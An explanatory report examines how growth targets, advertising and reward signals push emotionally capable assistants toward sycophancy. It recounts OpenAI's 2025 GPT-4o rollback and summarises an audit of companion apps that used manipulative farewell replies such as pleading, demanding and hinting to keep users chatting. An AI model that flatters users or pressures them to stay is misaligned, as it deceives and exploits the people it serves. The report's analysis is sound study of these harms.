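# Growth, usefulness and harm prevention in emotionally capable AI assistants: how companies choose and who holds them to account

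## What is an emotionally capable assistant, and what pressures meet when one is launched?

An emotionally capable assistant is a general-purpose AI assistant that responds to feelings as well as requests, speaks warmly or personally, and often remembers the user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. People mostly use them to write, plan and look things up, but some also tell them about a failing marriage or a panic attack. Their developers therefore have to decide how warm the assistant should be, how much it should remember, and what it should do when a user seems to be in trouble. They make these decisions while competing for users and money.

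"Emotionally capable" describes how the software behaves and leaves open whether it feels anything. The behaviour has several parts, and a product may have only some of them.

Recognising distress means noticing signs in what users type or say that they may be struggling, and responding accordingly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT's default model to spot such signs, calm the conversation and point people towards professional care. Answers that fell short of OpenAI's standard dropped by 65 to 80%, though OpenAI both set the standard and measured the results. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the signs can be subtle and scattered across many messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation, which makes them harder to spot than a single alarming sentence.

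A warm tone comes from wording, such as acknowledging a worry before answering the question or adding encouragement. Voice adds pace and intonation, and lets people talk while walking or lying in bed. Memory lets the assistant ask about a job interview the user mentioned last week. A persona is a stable character, sometimes with a name and a face. Voice and persona now appear even in office software. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that stay online around the clock and work on a user's tasks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese round-up of the launch, gives the example of phoning a dot after hours to have it rework the plans for a product launch. The user can also rename the dot and make it look like a rice ball or a big-eyed frog.

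### Assistants and companion apps

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or role play. They differ from general assistants in what companies sell them for, but people may use either kind of product for something else.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users mostly don't notice when they move from asking an assistant for practical help to confiding in it. The paper compares the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate, one mentions a private trouble, the other is kind about it, and the relationship changes. A worker who wants help with a tense email starts venting about the colleague who provoked it. A patient drafting questions for a doctor lets slip how frightened she is. The assistant replies reassuringly, and next time the user says a little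 more. Confiding is easier because the assistant is available late at night or straight after a quarrel, when friends may be asleep or may be the other party. It also feels safer with software, since there is less risk of embarrassment or of burdening anybody.

Part of the evidence for this sequence is an analysis of posts in Reddit's AI companion community, where many members describe starting with an ordinary task. Because these members did become attached, we can't estimate from their posts how many other people got help with an email and never became attached. Whatever that number is, a rule or safeguard that covers only companion apps will miss people who confide in a product they opened for something else.

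Seven companies matter most here. OpenAI, founded in 2015, launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic makes Claude and publishes a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. Google makes Gemini, Meta puts an assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The other two make companion apps. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and became very popular with teenagers. Luka sells Replika, a single companion that the user names and shapes. OpenAI has published the most about emotional use of its product, so there is less evidence about its rivals.

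### How many people use assistants this way

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Only a small share of their messages are about their feelings. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing. Of the 625 active ChatGPT users Zhao and colleagues recruited for their own experiment, 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Shi and colleagues, drawing on the companies' reports, put emotional support at roughly 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude.

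These percentages count messages or conversations, so a person who asks for comfort twice a year barely affects them. The share of people is much higher. In a nationally representative US survey cited by Shi and colleagues, around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support at some point. The percentages probably miss some cases too, because a scheme that files each message under one task would tend to put the tense email under "writing". Even a small percentage represents many exchanges, since Shi and colleagues speak of billions a day on these platforms, and 3% of one billion is 30 million.

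The best recent figures on young people come from a survey that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted among people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in November, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Gault gives the sample as more than 16,000, while Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the same study, gives 15,925. About 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion called the relationship "high quality", compared with only 12% of the Poles who had one, and in most countries the most common rating was middling.

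Other surveys have found both similar and much higher figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those said they found it easier to open up to it than to certain friends or family members. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. The surveys differ in age range and country, and "tried" could include a single use, but even the 52% for regular use is well above a third. Pollsters and respondents probably don't all mean the same thing by "companion". A third is a reasonable working figure for young people internationally, but having an AI companion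 doesn't necessarily mean considering it a close friend.

### How a company shapes an assistant and measures the result

The model behind an assistant first learns by predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't settle how the model will treat a person who is upset. That depends largely on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine how the model behaves and speaks. Improvements in what models can do also increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

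Much of post-training uses a reward signal, which is a score that people or another model give to the model's answers. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Suppose a woman writes that her sister insulted her at dinner and that she wants to cut off contact. One possible answer is that she is right and deserves better. Another is that the remark sounds hurtful, followed by a question about what led up to it. If raters score the agreeable answer higher across thousands of similar cases, the next version of the model will produce more agreeable answers, including to people who are wrong, even if no one at the company decided that it should.

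Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had pushed its GPT-4o model too far in this direction. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay written from inside OpenAI and published on the blog reservoirsamples, describes model behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and the way those decisions generalise, sometimes into behaviour that nobody intended. This seems right as a description of the technology, but companies are still responsible for testing for unintended behaviour.

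Before or during a launch, a company can run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. It often compares engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product. Typical measures are time spent, messages sent and return visits, which are easy and quick to collect. The test will record whether the woman with the sister comes back tomorrow, but not whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister.

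Emotional reliance is harder to measure. It means depending on an assistant for comfort or company in a way that displaces other relationships or is hard to give up. Someone who chats to an assistant every evening and still sees her friends may not be reliant. OpenAI treats reliance as a safety risk. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trains its model to discourage exclusive attachment and that clinicians help define unhealthy attachment.

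Heavy use is an obvious warning sign, but users' preferences can also shift at levels of use that would not look alarming in engagement data. Shi and colleagues describe a study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics. These are reported preferences, and a change in them does not mean that participants dropped their friends.

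### Growth, usefulness and harm prevention

Three pressures meet in the decision to launch an assistant, and growth is the most visible. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports a number of paying subscribers, including business subscriptions, equal to roughly one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users. Advertising helps to pay for the free tier, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annualised $1 billion less than 200 days after the advertisements began. Subscriptions and advertising both depend on people coming back, and rivals compete for the same people. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, CTV News noted US media reports that the company had expected to reach that number earlier in the year but had met stronger competition.

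Usefulness means that users get what they came for, whether that is a correct answer, a finished letter or some comfort. In its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should act, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Elsewhere OpenAI has cited time spent in ChatGPT, four times that of the next largest AI app, as a sign of momentum. The two statements can both be true, since a company can promote a usage figure without training its models to raise it. But somebody has to judge which time benefited the user, and that is much harder for an evening of confiding than for an hour of debugging.

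Harm prevention means keeping an assistant from worsening a crisis, encouraging a delusion, fostering reliance or exposing a child to something unsuitable. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had seen people turn to ChatGPT "in the most difficult of moments". With more than a billion users, even a rare failure affects many people. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced plans to let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user may need support. The same update reported that a court had brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, so the pressure to prevent harm is now legal as well as moral.

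The three pressures often favour the same answer. When a frightened patient is drafting questions for her doctor, a good assistant acknowledges her fear in a sentence, helps her write clear questions, and tells her which symptoms shouldn't wait for the appointment. She gets what she wanted, she is a little safer, and she will probably use the assistant again. There is also some evidence that safeguards needn't spoil ordinary use. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. In an internal test, users showed no meaningful preference in everyday chats between answers with the summaries and answers without them. The test measured which answers people preferred, so it reveals little about the rarer conversations in which a safeguard changes what the assistant does.

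Suppose a lonely man starts talking to an assistant at eleven at night, and at two he asks it not to go. He wants it to continue warmly, and for that night this may be the kindest thing it can do, since nobody else he knows is awake. Continuing also helps the company grow. On a flat subscription, his extra messages add to its computing costs, but he becomes more likely to return tomorrow and renew next month. Yet he is losing sleep, and if most nights go this way he may stop trying to see people. The safeguards may also be weaker three hours into a conversation, because OpenAI has listed their performance in long conversations among the things it needed to improve.

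The assistant could end the conversation, which would protect his sleep but might feel like another rejection. It could instead stay for a while, suggest that he rest, and ask whether there is someone he could ring in the morning. That seems like the best option, but he may find it irritating, and a rival's assistant may not do the same. In an A/B test, users would probably send more messages to a version that keeps talking, and he might well rate it higher too. Finding out whether he was lonelier by the spring would take a study lasting months, and the company may have to choose a version to launch well before then.

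## How does the need for growth shape the way an assistant talks?

A company that can't wait months to learn how its users fared has to choose between versions of its assistant using the measurements it already has, most of which it collects for business reasons. Investors and paying customers lead managers to set usage targets. Those targets influence which answers training rewards and which versions the company launches, and these choices shape the assistant's tone.

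### From revenue to a daily count of users

In November 2025 OpenAI was valued at $500 billion and needed billions more from investors for staff, chips and data centres, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Investors at that valuation are betting on later profits, and a growing audience is much of their evidence that those profits will come. Subscription renewals also depend on regular use. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026. It was also struggling to keep subscribers, and people inside the company worried about paying for its computing infrastructure.

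Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they were used to judging a system by whether it impressed people and didn't see why it mattered if anyone used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

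It is reasonable to measure return visits, because people tend to drop tools that don't help them. OpenAI, which calls its aim "healthy engagement", gives this as its reason for tracking them. But a count of visits doesn't distinguish between those in which the assistant fixed a user's spreadsheet and those in which it flattered her.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

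A company can meet a goal like that by finding new users or by getting existing users to return more often. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose each of them used it on three days a week (an invented figure). That makes about 343 million users on an average day, and 5% more would be 360 million. OpenAI could reach that number by finding 40 million new weekly users, or by getting each existing user to open ChatGPT on one extra day every six or seven weeks. A slightly friendlier manner might be enough to bring existing users back for that extra day, and it would cost much less than finding 40 million people.

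The reporting shows that the head of the product saw the safer model's lack of appeal as a problem for growth, but it doesn't show that the memo told anyone to make ChatGPT more flattering. In December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was apparently willing to postpone new revenue to keep the audience that advertising depends on. Early in 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder.

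### From the count to the tone

User numbers can affect an assistant's tone in two ways. If a company launches whichever candidate version has users who return most often, it selects for whatever brings people back, even if it never trained for that. The company can also include users' reactions in the reward signal during training. OpenAI concluded that it had given such reactions too much weight in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

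A small calculation shows how much can depend on the weight. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose training scores each answer like this:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The reward is a weighted average of quality, the score a careful expert would give the answer, and approval, how much users like it. Approval has weight w, between 0 and 1, and quality has weight 1 − w. For the woman who wants to cut off her sister, an honest answer that asks what led up to the insult scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer that tells her she is right scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The honest answer's reward is therefore 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. These are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, or w ≈ 0.43, and above that the flattering answer has the higher reward.

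When the weight w is 0.40, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.66. When w is 0.45, the flattering answer scores 0.68 and the honest one 0.665. That change in w is minor by most standards, but it would make training push the model toward the flattering answer in every similar conversation.

The threshold is the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality gap and the approval gap, so a company could also end up with a flattering assistant without changing w. If the people grading quality are slightly charmed by the flattering answer and give it 0.6, the threshold drops from 0.43 to 0.33. Real reward signals have more components, and developers don't usually know the true quality of an answer, which makes the problem harder to spot.

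Some experimental evidence suggests that flattery brings people back. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots were more likely to return to them and reported less satisfaction with seeing others in person. A company that tracked only return visits would have preferred the more sycophantic version and missed the lower satisfaction.

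Less is public about how OpenAI's rivals use engagement in training, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team outside OpenAI took chatbot models through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch. The team judged progress by A/B tests of engagement, how often people preferred the new answers, and the performance of its reward models. The paper reports that engagement kept improving while quality and safety held up. However, the safety measures it lists, rule violations and needless refusals, wouldn't show whether users were seeing less of their friends.

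### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money mostly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on continued use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half among the longest conversations. The app therefore often receives a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

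The researchers audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. None of Flourish's replies were manipulative.

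They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of the tactics. The participant could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended in one of these replies or a neutral one, and rated their intention to stop using the app.

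| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds stayed (average) | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite or neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
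| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

In the remaining tactic, which made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, the companion carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The researchers did not test this tactic.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, and the hint worked best by a wide margin. The paper's summary gives the largest increase as 14 times, though the averages imply closer to 16. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while with the other tactics some of the extra typing came from anger, as people told Jessie off. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote back, and found that three-quarters of those participants repeated that they were leaving.

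Users' intention to quit matters most to a company deciding which tactics to keep. Pleading and grabbing put people off, so a business that wants renewals has a reason to remove them. The hint did not put people off in this way. An A/B test on engagement would favour it, and a later check on cancellations might well show no problem.

The participants were paid and met Jessie only once, and the hint kept them less than a minute and a half longer than a polite goodbye did. Attached users might respond more strongly. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to the urge to look after someone, so a user who leaves both gives up a source of comfort and abandons somebody who seems to need them. This prediction still needs testing. In the experiment with Jessie, pleading was the least effective of the five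 tactics, and guilt explained none of the results.

The audit also can't show why the apps behave like this. Developers may have written the tactics into their instructions, or training may have produced them without anyone noticing. The apps' rates also don't consistently match their business models. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, was the only app that sold no premium extras, which fits the idea that money matters. But it is a single app, and its makers designed it for wellbeing from the start.

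De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their percentages don't apply to those assistants. A general assistant has less reason to plead with users, but it can still hint without pretending to have feelings. It could end its answer about the sister by mentioning that the user may have missed one thing in her last message.

### How advertising changes the incentive

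On a flat subscription, the lonely man's extra messages only add to the company's costs, but with advertising, each extra answer is another place where an advertisement could go. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the price of a thousand views of a ChatGPT advertisement had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, one view brings in 2.5 cents, so the company needs 320 views to match a month of ChatGPT Go, the $8 subscription, compared with 133 at $60.

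Advertising also gives a company a reason to steer a conversation towards something for sale. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising, gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would explore the possible causes, but advertising would add a reason to look for a product to offer.

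OpenAI's answer to this is to keep advertisements separate from replies. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) promises that advertisements will not influence answers and will always be labelled. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another finds the advertisement, although the second uses a language model to interpret the chat. This design largely deals with the worry about steering, if OpenAI keeps to it.

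Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers reward time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. This seems right, because more visits create more places to show advertisements, whichever system chooses them. OpenAI has pledged, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But that pledge doesn't cover the Code Orange goal, which counted people per day, because a company could raise that number without lengthening anyone's visit.

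Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who worked on safety policy and pricing at OpenAI, resigned over the advertisements in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she doesn't think advertising is bad in itself and accepts that models are expensive to run. But she objects that OpenAI is building a business "that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted by Gizmodo, which adds that nothing binds the company to its pledge. Hitzig made this argument in the week the test began, so it is a forecast, not evidence that advertising has changed how ChatGPT talks.

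OpenAI restricts ads in the conversations where they would be most objectionable. Its rules in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) bar ads for users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be, and bar ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company checks whether a conversation is suitable, partly to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users. So the lonely man should see no ads while he talks about being lonely. He may see one the next morning when he asks for a recipe, and OpenAI can choose it using both that request and his past chats, unless he has turned off the use of past chats. OpenAI earns nothing directly when he confides in ChatGPT, but if confiding makes him a daily user, the company will have more chances to show him ads.

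### Where the two companies stand now

Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the free and Go plans. Six weeks later it reported that they had no effect on its own measures of consumer trust. By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries rather than 89, and reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. The more expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages.

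Anthropic still rules out advertising in Claude. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*, published in late November 2026, suggests that the company's stock market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position. The refusal probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because so much of Anthropic's business is with companies. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports 11,900 customers above $100,000. Anthropic has not bound itself to the policy, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it ever has to reconsider.

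### When restraint pays

The opposing argument is that restraint helps a company grow, at least over a few years. A subscriber pays the same however much she types, so the most profitable customer gets a good answer quickly, leaves and renews. Flattery also produces wrong answers, and people who act on them may stop trusting the product. De Freitas and colleagues note that sessions on companion apps last as long as sessions on games, yet the apps lose many users in the long run. Their participants also said they would warn others about an app that pleaded with them to stay or role-played grabbing them.

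This argument holds when the person paying can recognise a bad answer and easily go elsewhere. For example, if an employer buys an assistant for its programmers, flattery won't make broken code run, the programmers will complain, and the employer can switch supplier when the contract ends. A company that earns most of its money from such customers has a strong commercial reason to make its assistant honest. If it trains a single model for everybody, people who use it to talk about their families may benefit too.

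The argument that users will leave a bad assistant is much weaker when they like the fault. A woman whose assistant tells her she is right about her sister gets no clear sign if it is wrong, as a programmer does when code fails. A user who has become reliant on an assistant counts as an excellent subscriber in the company's accounts because they never cancel. Memory also makes leaving harder, since a rival's assistant won't have a record of the user's job interview last week. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, so they have no subscription to cancel if it serves them badly.

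Timing also matters, because losing a reputation takes longer than meeting a quarterly target. The Code Orange goal ran for less than three months, so a manager trying to meet it would have had little reason to think about the subscribers a more flattering assistant might lose the following summer.

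## How do companies decide whether a new version is fit to launch?

Before releasing a new version, a company puts it through a launch review, a series of tests and decisions that can stop the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its launch review in detail. The company published this account after the review had let a bad update through.

OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Engineers often tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined them into one candidate version. Changes that look harmless separately can do harm together, so the review has to catch any harm the combination causes.

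### What each part of the review can detect

Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, which makes them good at showing when a new version has become worse at something the company already measures, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025 OpenAI's review had no test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was already part of the Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but the review did not yet include their work.

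Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to each candidate, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. But there are few of these designers, and they can't easily put themselves in the place of someone who has confided in the assistant every night for months. It is also hard to know how much weight to give their impressions when the test results are all good.

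OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a model has to pass them to launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, and for the most advanced models they included attempts by testers inside and outside the company to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. A test built around malicious users won't catch a flattering answer to a woman who wants to cut off her sister, because she isn't asking for anything forbidden.

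A candidate that has done well so far goes to a small A/B test. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use each version. This test is the only part of the review that involves ordinary users with their own troubles, but it measures just what they like and do.

### The April 2025 update

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried those on some of its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

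OpenAI had added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It had also changed how memory worked and how up to date the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The weight on approval in the earlier calculation had increased. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

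Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check and found that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. The difference matters because overruling vague unease is more forgivable than overruling people who have named the fault. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. Even so, the people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's tone had noticed something was wrong, and OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the A/B results.

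OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update solely because of its testers' impressions, even though the update had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

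The review missed the flattery, but the public caught it within a weekend, probably in part because it was so absurd that people posted examples for fun. A version that flattered more tactfully might have stayed in use for months.

Something like that seems to have happened with the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and which employees called GG. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman admitted had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. OpenAI told users that this version gave more balanced responses, which was true compared with HH. A less validating default model didn't arrive until August, with GPT-5.

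An A/B test is bad at catching gradual drift toward flattery because it compares a candidate with the version already in use. If each update flatters a little more than the last and users like it a little better, every update will do well in its test. The early warning in this case came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

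Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Anthropic's test shows that testing for sycophancy was feasible, but not what Anthropic would do with a model that failed the test and delighted its users.

### Why a small A/B test misses rare harm

Suppose OpenAI had wanted its A/B test to look for serious harm as well as approval. Later in 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 people. Imagine a new version that raises this rate by a fifth, to 0.084%, and so adds 112,000 people a week. A standard formula gives the number of users, n, that the test needs in each group:

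n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate, 0.0007, and p₂ is the new one, 0.00084. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two versions are equally safe (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The test therefore needs about 620,000 users in each group. We would expect about 434 users of the old version and 521 users of the new one to show these signs.

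With 10,000 users in each group, we would expect 7 people in one group and 8.4 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test of this size could reliably detect a change only if the rate roughly tripled. But the same test could detect a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of users who come back the next day (invented figures). A small test can therefore show that a new version is good for growth while revealing almost nothing about its effect on the most vulnerable users.

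Running the test is even harder in practice. Someone has to count the cases, and in spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Any search software will also make mistakes. If it caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, the test would need about 1.4 million users in each group. The test would also have to run long enough for the harm to appear.

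OpenAI had enough users for two groups of 620,000, which together would have been about 0.25% of the 500 million weekly users reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback. But 620,000 people would then have been using a version that nobody had shown to be safe, and about 87 more of them than usual would have shown signs of a serious illness. It is better to collect difficult conversations and run the new version on all of them before any user sees it. That makes rare cases common in the test, although it won't show how often they occur in real use.

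### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements on the rollback, OpenAI made several commitments:

- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give spot checks more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the review, and improve its other offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
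- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would change how it used feedback, so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

Outsiders can check the promise about announcements. When OpenAI changed the default model for free users in August 2026, it published a separate report on the update's safety tests, called a system card (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). In April 2025 it had issued only release notes, which it later admitted didn't contain enough information. The promise to block launches matters more but is harder to check, because a company that stops a release doesn't have to tell anyone.

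### Would a failure on emotional reliance stop a release?

OpenAI first published scores for emotional reliance in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two sets of difficult conversations, one testing whether the model encourages unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT and the other testing how it responds to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is the proportion that don't break OpenAI's rules.

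OpenAI launched the August version of GPT-5 before these tests for emotional reliance and mental health existed. That version later scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, while the October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often ordinary conversations went wrong. The experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted said GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. But when GPT-5 launched, more than three months after OpenAI had promised to let behaviour block a launch, the company's review still had no measure of emotional reliance. OpenAI later added both tests to its standard review, as it noted when it released GPT-5.1.

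OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time, shows what happens to a disappointing score. OpenAI tested the models on recordings that users had agreed to share, and on synthetic prompts that it wrote to cover difficult cases and converted into speech.

| Emotional reliance test | Earlier model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
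| Voice for paid users, real recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 |
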